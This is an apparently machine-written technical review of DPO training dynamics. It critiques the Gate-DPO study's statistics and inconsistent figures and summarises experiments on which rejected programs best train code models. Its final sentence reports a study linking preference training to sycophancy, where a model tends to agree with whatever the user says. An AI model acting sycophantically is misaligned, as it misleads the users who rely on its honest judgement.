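and training treats $g$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Mouiche and Bahi use τ = 0.10 and α = 50, which gives the following values.

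| Mean log-probability per token of the rejected response | $s$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The cooling weight from the image-caption experiments does much the same job, but its input is the mean log-probability itself.

The gate changes the weight on the rejected response's gradient to $gc$, while the weight on the chosen response's gradient remains $c$. It also affects $c$ itself, which shrinks as the margin in the loss grows. Because the gate leaves part of the rejected response's fall out of that margin, $c$ shrinks more slowly and training keeps pushing the chosen response up for longer.

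At the invented checkpoint A, with changes of −6 and −20, both DPO weights were 0.020. If the rejected response has a mean log-probability of −3 per token, $g$ is 0.08 and the margin in the loss falls from +14 to −4.5. The weight on the chosen response then rises to 0.061, and the weight on the rejected one drops to 0.005. So a higher Δchosen under Gate-DPO may come as much from the stronger upward push on the chosen response as from the weaker downward push on the rejected one.

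The second effect also contradicts a corollary in the first version of the paper, that the gate never strengthens the push on a rejected response. The corollary holds only if $c$ is the same for both losses. If the chosen response's log-probability has not changed, the rejected one's has fallen by 100, and $g$ is 0.5, the DPO weight is about 0.0000045. The gated weight on the rejected response is also small, at 0.00033, but it is more than 70 times larger.

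A token-level version of the gate replaces $s$ with the tenth percentile of the token probabilities in the rejected response, and uses τ = 0.005. This version hardly closes, since $g$ is σ(−0.25), or 0.44, even at a probability of zero, as Mouiche and Bahi acknowledge in the revision. They report an average gate value of 0.58 to 0.69 during training, and conclude that the benefit must come from precisely locating improbable tokens rather than from strongly suppressing the push.

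The sensitivity test in the Gate-DPO study makes it hard to rule out that the gate acts much like a constant factor. Δchosen stayed between +3.71 and +4.19 as α varied from 10 to 90. With α = 10, the token-level gate is 0.49 when the tenth percentile of token probabilities is zero and 0.61 when it is 0.05, so most rejected responses get nearly the same factor. If an almost constant factor works as well as a selective one, the precise location of improbable tokens can't matter much. A run of DPO-Shift with a fixed factor of about 0.6 would test this directly.

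### Four models and five losses

Mouiche and Bahi also applied the gate to other losses and to three more models. One of these losses, Cal-DPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss that pull $d(y_w)$ towards $1/(2\beta)$ and $d(y_l)$ towards $-1/(2\beta)$. With β = 0.1, these targets are +5 and −5. The table shows Δrejected without the gate and with the sequence-level gate.

| Training | Pythia-410M | Qwen-0.5B | Qwen1.5-7B | LLaMA-7B |
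|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −26.35, −7.31 | −30.47, −6.37 | −10.45, −1.58 | −0.88, −0.41 |
| DPO after extended SFT | −23.26, −16.87 | −22.60, −11.81 | −9.35, −6.67 | +0.15, +0.27 |
| DPO-Shift | −25.40, −7.25 | −27.23, −6.17 | −9.20, −1.41 | −0.80, −0.34 |
| IPO | −9.43, −6.46 | −8.36, −5.60 | −2.16, −1.02 | −0.64, −0.28 |
| Cal-DPO | −6.74, −5.64 | −6.03, −4.94 | −1.07, −0.71 | −0.43, −0.22 |

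There are 40 gated runs, counting those with the token-level gate. In 38 of them, the log-probabilities of rejected responses fell less than without the gate. The two exceptions are the LLaMA-7B runs after extended SFT, where they didn't fall even without the gate. The smaller fall is expected, because the gate weakens the push on rejected responses. It isn't an improvement in itself, since DPO is meant to lower these log-probabilities.

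The ungated columns are more informative because they compare existing methods under one protocol. IPO and Cal-DPO already avoid most of the fall on Pythia-410M, and adding the gate to Cal-DPO changes Δrejected by only 1.1. DPO-Shift reduces the fall by 4 to 12 per cent compared with DPO, which suggests that its factor was close to 1. Extended SFT helps somewhat on the two small models. Mouiche and Bahi note that, after extended SFT, the sequence-level gate with τ = 0.03 failed to fix Δchosen on Pythia-410M.

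LLaMA-7B is the exception. In the first version of the paper, standard DPO on Anthropic-HH gave it a Δchosen of only −0.09. If that figure still applies, its Δmargin is about 0.8, and a pair with that margin has a loss of 0.65, compared with 0.69 before training. The model had barely begun to learn the preferences, so its small Δchosen doesn't show that it is resistant to a larger fall. Size doesn't explain the result either, because Qwen1.5-7B is about as large and the log-probabilities of its rejected responses fell roughly twelve times as far.

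The first version also included results for three of the four models on UltraFeedback. Under DPO, Δchosen was −6.24 for Pythia-410M, −7.16 for Qwen-0.5B and +0.96 for LLaMA-7B. With the gate, Δchosen was positive for all three models on both datasets, ranging from +0.57 to +8.43. The largest gain was 14.67, for Pythia-410M on UltraFeedback.

Mouiche and Bahi drew a much broader conclusion from these figures, that controlling the gradients can reduce the need for large models. Their evidence was that Δchosen rose further in the gated Pythia-410M than in the ungated LLaMA-7B. But Δchosen measures each model's change from its own starting checkpoint, so a weak model that gains 8 can still assign the chosen answers far less probability than a strong one that gains 1. Δchosen also doesn't measure the quality of what a model writes.

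The revision corrects two problems with Cal-DPO. In the first version, Mouiche and Bahi ran Cal-DPO with β = 0.001, which puts the targets at +500 and −500. A response with a log-probability of −130 can gain at most 130. The revision uses β = 0.1, as in the original implementation of Cal-DPO. The first version also placed the gate inside the squared term for the rejected response. At β = 0.1, this would have moved the target from −5 to −5/$g$, or −50 when $g$ = 0.1, so the gate would have pushed the response further down when it was meant to protect it. Mouiche and Bahi explain this in the revision and move the gate outside the square.

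### Do the figures agree with each other?

Δmargin should equal Δchosen minus Δrejected if all three come from the same pairs. This holds for most rows of the main table. For DPO, −11.90 − (−26.35) = 14.45, and for the sequence-level gate, 1.17 − (−7.31) = 8.48.

Under the written protocol, the figures would agree to two decimal places only by luck, because Δchosen averages over the chosen answer and its variants, while Δmargin uses only the original pairs. So either the table uses the original answers alone, or Mouiche and Bahi calculated the margin by subtracting the averages. The first would be better, because one of the "preferred" variants in their published example starts with a leftover rewriting instruction.

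The row for DPO after extended SFT fails the check. Its Δchosen of −12.20 and Δrejected of −23.26 give a margin of 11.06, but the table has 8.86. Both −12.20 and 8.86 appear in the first version, which had no column for Δrejected, so the revision most likely combined old figures with a new measurement. The error is modest and doesn't change the order of DPO and the gated version, but it makes extended SFT appear to reduce the margin more than it did.

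The two conflicting DPO baselines mentioned earlier, −11.90 and −4.84, come from experiments with the same training budget. The second experiment tested the threshold τ, and its gated results at τ = 0.10 also differ from those in the first.

| Δchosen on Pythia-410M | Main table | Threshold experiment |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −4.84 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence-level, τ = 0.10 | +1.17 | +3.50 |
| Difference | 13.07 | 8.34 |

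The gate does better in both columns, but the two DPO baselines differ by 7.06, more than half of the gain in the main table. A different random seed, a different set of scored responses or a change in the scoring could explain this gap. Until someone repeats the runs with several seeds, a difference of two or three units between methods in this study is very weak evidence that one is better.

The threshold experiment also shows why Δchosen is a poor basis for choosing τ. Δchosen rises to +5.13 at τ = 0.15 and to +5.79 at τ = 0.20, the highest threshold tested. As τ increases, the gate closes for more responses, and with $g$ = 0 the loss would only raise the probability of the chosen answer, much as SFT does. Tuning τ for the highest Δchosen would therefore remove the comparison with the rejected answer altogether.

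Mouiche and Bahi keep τ = 0.10 as a moderate choice and describe the method as robust because every sequence-level setting from 0.05 to 0.20 succeeded. In the first version of the paper, only settings from 0.08 to 0.15 succeeded. That version used 2,000 training examples and had a third condition for success, a limit on how much the gate could shrink the preference gap. The revision requires only a positive Δchosen and a negative Δrejected, so some of the apparent robustness may come from the easier test.

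### Losing text that nobody wants

Δothers improved more than any other quantity, from −27.55 to −1.42. Mouiche and Bahi interpret a negative value as collateral damage, but the average covers only scrambled text and fluent text that doesn't answer the prompt, both of which a good model should rarely write. The result shows that the gated model's log-probabilities changed less on text that training had no reason to affect, but it doesn't show that the model kept more useful knowledge.

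The rewritings that keep the chosen answer's meaning would be more informative, but the protocol groups them with the chosen answer, so Δothers would not reflect a loss of good alternatives.

### Thirty prompts, judged twice

To find out whether the healthier numbers lead to better answers, Mouiche and Bahi compared gated and ungated versions of Pythia-410M and LLaMA-7B. Each model answered 30 prompts from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 then chose which of two answers, shown in random order, was closer in meaning to a reference answer, with no ties allowed. In the paper's revised version, the gated model's win rate ranges from 52.0 to 68.7 per cent across the 32 comparisons.

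A win rate near 50 per cent on 30 prompts has a standard error of 9.1 points. Mouiche and Bahi ran each comparison twice, but they used the same seeds for sampling and ordering the answers, and set the judges' temperature to zero. The second run therefore had the same answers in the same order, and could differ only through small variations in the judges' output. It adds almost no information about how the models would do on other prompts, so it doesn't reduce the error to the 6.5 points expected from 60 independent judgements.

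*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends sampling new answers to reduce the variance, and gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for related scores. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, cites a more than threefold increase over the naive error from this correction. Here, if the second run duplicated the first, the correct error is 9.1 points, about 1.4 times the naive one.

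Even that figure relies on a normal approximation. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show that this approximation usually makes error bars too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. An exact binomial test avoids the problem. With 30 prompts, a model needs at least 21 wins, or 70 per cent, to rule out an even contest in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and none of the 32 win rates is that high.

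All 32 comparisons favour the gate, but they are not independent. If they were, and the gate made no difference, this would happen less than once in four billion attempts. However, they all use the same 30 prompts, both judges assess the same answers, and both versions of the gate are compared with the same ungated model. A few prompts that happen to suit the gated models could therefore tip many of the comparisons at once. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends modelling the questions and the models together, with a correction for the number of comparisons. This would require the result for each prompt. The totals suggest an advantage for the gate, but give no reliable estimate of its size. They are even less useful for choosing between the two versions. The sequence-level version did better in 11 of 16 matched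 settings, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

The win rates also have a problem. Each of the 60 judgements is a win or a loss, so every win rate must be a multiple of one sixtieth.

| Wins out of 60 | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 31 | 51.7 |
| 32 | 53.3 |
| 41 | 68.3 |
| 42 | 70.0 |

Two runs of 30 prompts can't produce a win rate of 52.0 or 68.7 per cent. Missing judgements can't explain the higher figure, because no whole number of wins out of 66 or fewer rounds to 68.7 per cent. Both figures would be possible with 150 judgements, as 78 and 103 wins, so perhaps there were five runs instead of two, though this is only a guess. The description and the table can't both be right, but this doesn't mean that the gate failed to help.

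The first version had a different comparison, which used 100 prompts, LLaMA-7B, and GPT-4 as the judge. The token-level Gate-DPO model beat the DPO model 59 per cent of the time, with a standard error of about 5 points, so chance could also explain that result. The two clearest results were win rates of 64 and 68 per cent against Cal-DPO, but that version of Cal-DPO had the unreachable targets.

The instruction to the judges could also favour the gated models, as similar instructions could in the DPO-Shift and ACPO comparisons. Any such bias should be weaker here, because the models were trained on Anthropic-HH, while the reference answers came from UltraFeedback.

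Mouiche and Bahi call the comparison a pilot and leave human and standard benchmark evaluations to future work. They admit that both kinds of model often got stuck in repetition, which they attribute to the small training budget. When the models were asked to describe the sea from a beach, GPT-5.4 chose the DPO model's answer, which repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times. The gated model's answer explained how to photograph a piece of paper and build a 3D model of the sea, then started to loop.

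## Code models ranked by unit tests: do the log-probability measures agree?

Thirty prompts and an automatic judge are too little evidence to show whether better-looking log-probabilities lead to better answers. Code is easier to mark, because a unit test runs the program on a known input and checks the output. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 5,000 programming problems and recorded how DPO had changed the log-probabilities of fixed answers. The best predictor of test scores was a log-probability measured before DPO began, but it explained only a small part of the differences in scores.

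### Changing only the rejected programs

The students were four Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each first went through SFT on 75,752 GPT-4o solutions that had passed their tests, then one epoch of DPO with β = 0.1 on 24,248 other problems. In each preference pair, the chosen answer was a correct GPT-4o solution and the rejected program failed at least one test.

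For a given student, the runs differed only in which model had written the rejected programs: a smaller model, the student before SFT, or the student after SFT. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had recommended the student's own answers, arguing that they contain the mistakes it really makes. The table shows the results for the 14-billion-parameter student. Sampled accuracy is the average success rate over four random attempts at each problem, and greedy accuracy is the success rate from a single attempt that always takes the most likely token.

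| Training after SFT | Sampled accuracy (%) | Greedy accuracy (%) | Solved in at least one of four attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 61.7 | 72.4 |
| More SFT, on the chosen answers | 60.9 | 62.5 | 72.7 |
| DPO, rejected programs from 0.5B model | 62.5 | 64.2 | 73.5 |
| DPO, from 1.5B model | 62.0 | 63.6 | 73.2 |
| DPO, from 3B model | 62.6 | 64.3 | 74.0 |
| DPO, from 7B model | 61.6 | 64.4 | 73.1 |
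| DPO, from the student before SFT | 59.6 | 62.0 | 72.3 |
| DPO, from the student after SFT | 58.2 | 63.3 | 73.7 |

With 5,000 problems, the standard error is at most about 0.7 points, so the three-point gap between the 3B model and the student before SFT is well beyond chance. All 18 combinations of a student and a smaller source beat both versions of the student's own programs on sampled accuracy. Smaller models also need less computing power. For the 72B student, Cai and colleagues estimate that the 0.5B model needs about a hundredth as much to generate the rejected programs.

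However, the advantage depends on the score used. Training the 14B student against its own post-SFT programs gave the lowest sampled accuracy but the second-highest share of problems solved at least once. This would happen if the model spread its probability over more programs, and Ren and Sutherland's four-output example shows how lowering the probability of a likely output can flatten the distribution. The 72B student's greedy accuracy with its own pre-SFT programs was 68.3 per cent, about the same as the 68.1 to 68.6 per cent with programs from smaller sources.

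The mathematics results are also mixed. On MATH-500, the 3B source beat the 14B student's pre-SFT answers by 1.9 points. But for the 72B student, three of the four smaller Qwen sources did very slightly worse than its own answers. The test has only 500 problems, so such small differences are weak evidence.

### Mixed, reassigned and shuffled programs

Cai and colleagues varied the source gradually by mixing the 14B student's pre-SFT programs with programs from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. As the Llama share rose from 0 to 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, sampled accuracy rose from 59.73 to 61.58, 62.04, 62.67 and 63.28 per cent. Replacing the first quarter of the student's programs accounted for more than half the gain.

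Another experiment tested whether the rejected program has to be a failed attempt at the same problem. Cai and colleagues reassigned the smaller model's programs to other problems, renaming the main function to fit and checking that the program still failed. They then shuffled the tokens of these programs, which destroyed the syntax, and finally tried gibberish of the same length. The table shows sampled accuracy in per cent.

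| Student | More SFT only | Gibberish | Reassigned and shuffled | Reassigned | Original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.30 | 57.37 | 57.90 | 58.65 | 58.53 |
| 14B | 60.89 | 60.92 | 61.65 | 61.97 | 62.63 |
| 32B | 64.50 | 64.52 | 65.20 | 65.25 | 65.53 |
| 72B | 65.00 | 65.24 | 65.69 | 66.36 | 67.53 |

Using gibberish as the rejected answer added little to extra SFT, except for the 7B student. Shuffled code did better than gibberish for all four students, and reassigned programs did better still, so part of the benefit doesn't come from correcting a specific mistake. The gains from one type of rejected answer to the next are often only half a point, but their direction is consistent. Surprisingly, for the three smaller students, gibberish was a better rejected answer than the student's own pre-SFT program.

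### Log-probability before DPO

Cai and colleagues computed several measures that could have predicted these rankings without running any code. The table shows four of them for the 14B student, with the sources in order of sampled accuracy. The last row gives each measure's rank correlation with sampled accuracy, calculated from the six sources listed.

| Source of rejected programs | Sampled accuracy (%) | Reference log-probability per token | Gradient length per token (× 1,000) | Δchosen | Pairs where chosen held or rose and rejected fell (%) |
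|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model | 62.6 | −0.29 | 17.7 | −10.19 | 12.5 |
| 0.5B model | 62.5 | −0.38 | 16.9 | −6.67 | 11.7 |
| 1.5B model | 62.0 | −0.27 | 17.0 | −10.92 | 7.8 |
| 7B model | 61.6 | −0.22 | 13.3 | −8.80 | 12.3 |
| Student before SFT | 59.6 | −0.23 | 13.5 | −8.23 | 9.6 |
| Student after SFT | 58.2 | −0.09 | 9.5 | −6.79 | 5.3 |
| Rank correlation | | −0.89 | +0.89 | −0.31 | +0.71 |

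The reference log-probability measures how likely the rejected programs are under the reference model before DPO. Rejected programs with lower reference log-probabilities tended to train better students, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.97 across the four. Much of this correlation comes from the student's own post-SFT programs, which are bound to be likely under the reference model because it generated them. Among the six smaller sources for the 72B student, the correlation is only about −0.30.

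An experiment by Cai and colleagues gives firmer evidence that this log-probability matters. They drew eight programs per problem from each source and trained the 14B student on selections that favoured either the less likely or the more likely ones. The programs compared for each problem had passed the same fraction of tests. Favouring the less likely programs gave better results for all five sources, by 0.45 to 1.26 points.

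But the effect is too small to explain the advantage of the smaller models. Favouring unlikely programs from the 14B student's pre-SFT version brought their mean reference log-probability to −0.363 per token, the same as for randomly picked programs from the 3B model. Sampled accuracy was still three points lower with the first set (59.9 per cent) than with the second (62.9 per cent).

The smaller model's programs may fail more badly. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes the gap in ability between two models from the gap in quality within a particular pair, and measures the second separately because pairs from the same two models can differ enormously. Cai and colleagues matched the fraction of tests passed between selections from one source, but not between sources.

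### Changes during DPO

Cai and colleagues also scored a fixed set of answers to 512 prompts at every checkpoint of the 14B student's training. Δchosen at the end of training was the least useful measure in the table. It was negative in all six runs, including the four that clearly improved the model, and the best source had one of the largest falls. It was −6.67 with the 0.5B model's programs and −6.79 with the student's post-SFT programs, although sampled accuracy differed by more than four points between those two runs.

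A better measure was the share of pairs in which the chosen answer's log-probability held or rose while the rejected answer's fell. Ranking by this share correctly placed the best and worst sources, but it put the 1.5B model below the student's pre-SFT version, although the pre-SFT version led to a model 2.4 points less accurate. Even in the best run, only one in eight pairs showed this pattern.

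Keeping chosen answers probable may have more to do with preserving old abilities than with gaining new ones. Cai and colleagues report that the share of chosen answers that kept their probability had a correlation of −0.72 with the number of problems the model could solve before DPO but not after, and +0.51 with the overall gain. These are two of 18 correlations, so some would look strong by chance. The appendix gives the number of sources as both six and seven. The reported rank correlation of 0.071 between Δchosen and the gain is possible with seven sources but not with six, so one source is missing from the listed results.

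Δrejected is available for three sources:

| Source of rejected programs | Δchosen | Δrejected | Δmargin | Sampled accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model | −10.2 | −63.5 | +53.3 | 62.6 |
| Student before SFT | −8.2 | −44.4 | +36.1 | 59.6 |
| Student after SFT | −6.8 | −16.3 | +9.6 | 58.2 |

Here, a larger fall in the log-probability of the rejected answers and a wider margin go with higher sampled accuracy. In the larger set, however, the rank correlation between the size of the fall and the test gain was only 0.11. When the rejected answers were gibberish, DPO lowered their log-probability more than that of any real code, yet the model scored barely better than one given extra SFT. A large fall can mean only that the model found the rejected text easy to tell apart from good code.

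Testing a measure on only one student can be misleading, as the length of the average gradient of the rejected programs' log-probabilities shows. Measured at the start of DPO, this length gave nearly the same order as sampled accuracy for the 14B student, but the order differed for the 72B student. There, the pre-SFT programs had the second-longest gradient and the second-lowest accuracy, while the 7B model's programs had the second-shortest gradient and the highest accuracy.

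### Why the same fall can have different effects

A first-order calculation by Cai and colleagues helps to explain these failures. Let $u$ be the gradient of the model's expected test score, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves the score most. Let $\bar g_q$ be the average gradient of the log-probabilities of rejected programs from source $q$, and $\bar g_0$ the same for a comparison source. After one small step from the reference model, the difference in expected score between the two sources is approximately

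$$\eta\,\frac{\beta}{2}\,\langle u,\; \bar g_0 - \bar g_q\rangle$$

The chosen answers cancel out because both runs use the same ones. The remainder depends on the rejected gradient's direction relative to $u$ as well as its length, and neither Δchosen nor Δrejected contains $u$.

Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a task that asks for the largest number in a list. A rejected program that returns the smallest number gets the main idea wrong, so lowering its probability favours the right idea. Another rejected program finds the largest number but returns zero if all the numbers are negative. Lowering the probability of this near miss corrects the error, but also works against the correct idea it shares with the chosen answer. A strong student's mistakes may more often be near misses, but we can't confirm this from the formula because Cai and colleagues did not measure $u$.

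### RC-DPO: changing the dynamics directly

Correlations between runs can't show whether raising Δchosen would improve a given model. RC-DPO offers a more direct test. It applies to DPO the reward calibration that Chen, Wu and colleagues developed to counter overlapping gradients. If $L_w$ and $L_l$ are the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, the method replaces them in the loss with

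$$\tilde L_w = \alpha L_w + (1-\alpha)\,\text{sg}(L_w), \qquad \tilde L_l = \frac{1}{\alpha} L_l + \Big(1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big)\text{sg}(L_l), \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}}$$

The operator sg keeps a value but treats it as a constant when computing gradients, so α rescales only the gradients. If the rejected gradient is four times as long as the chosen one, α is 2, which doubles the chosen gradient and halves the rejected one. Chen, Wu and colleagues report that the rescaling added 24 minutes to a run of about 11 hours on Mistral-7B.

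Cai and colleagues trained the 14B student with both losses on three sources. BigCodeBench is a separate set of programming problems.

| Source | Loss | Δchosen | Δrejected | Pairs where chosen held or rose and rejected fell (%) | Greedy accuracy (%) | BigCodeBench, sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model | DPO | −10.19 | −63.46 | 12.5 | 64.34 | 51.12 |
| 3B model | RC-DPO | −5.89 | −53.97 | 18.6 | 64.34 | 50.86 |
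| Student before SFT | DPO | −8.23 | −44.35 | 9.6 | 61.96 | 49.06 |
| Student before SFT | RC-DPO | −5.71 | −39.03 | 12.9 | 62.52 | 48.84 |
| Student after SFT | DPO | −6.79 | −16.34 | 5.3 | 63.32 | 45.70 |
| Student after SFT | RC-DPO | −11.65 | −22.55 | 1.0 | 62.16 | 44.96 |

With the 3B model's programs, RC-DPO nearly halved the fall in the chosen answers' log-probability, but greedy accuracy did not change. With the student's pre-SFT programs, one score rose and the other fell, both slightly and within sampling error. After calibration, the two runs had almost the same Δchosen, but the run with the 3B model's programs still scored 1.8 points higher.

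With the post-SFT programs, RC-DPO made the log-probabilities of the chosen answers fall further, and both test scores dropped. A possible reason is that these programs have small gradients. If their gradients are smaller than those of the chosen answers, α is below 1, and the method weakens the upward push on the chosen answers and strengthens the downward push on the rejected ones.

This contrasts with the judged chat results for Pythia-2.8B, where calibrated DPO did well. RC-DPO can change the log-probabilities as intended without making a model better at writing code.

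### Other tasks and starting points

All the students in the main study are Qwen2.5 models. The smaller models can come from another family, since rejected programs from three Llama models worked better than the student's own in all nine code comparisons, but it is unclear whether Llama students would benefit in the same way.

The reference model's earlier training may matter even more. Every reference model had already been trained on correct teacher answers, which makes its remaining mistakes more likely to be near misses. SFT on good answers can also make a later fall in Δchosen more likely, as Rafailov and colleagues argued. A student model without this training might have a different best source and different log-probability curves.

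Unit tests and answer checks also guarantee that the chosen answer is right and the rejected one wrong, which is rarely possible in open conversation. For conversation, *SODA* reports better results when the rejected answers are the student's own. GPT-4o scored a Qwen student with three billion parameters at 49.2 when the rejected answers were its own, 48.0 when they came from a similar-sized Llama model, and 47.7 when they were deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini. None of the alternatives was a smaller Qwen model, so this isn't a direct contradiction. Replacing the original answers with new ones from the partly trained student lowered the score to between 47.8 and 48.5, which agrees with the poor results for post-SFT programs.

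Other studies change the chosen answers too, which makes the effect of the rejected ones harder to isolate. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) improved an 8B model using pairs in which a 3B model wrote the chosen answer and a 1.5B model wrote the rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen answers often matters more than the choice of rejected ones. But with the chosen answers fixed, the 14B student's score still differed by 4.5 points depending on the source of the rejected programs.

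Pairing a large model's answers with a small model's does not guarantee a gain. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from a 32B and a 0.6B model improved Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct by only 0.17 points on average over seven benchmarks, compared with 3.18 points for an existing preference dataset. Training on such pairs can also have side effects that unit tests would miss. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) links training on neutral answers from a large and a small model to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever the user says.
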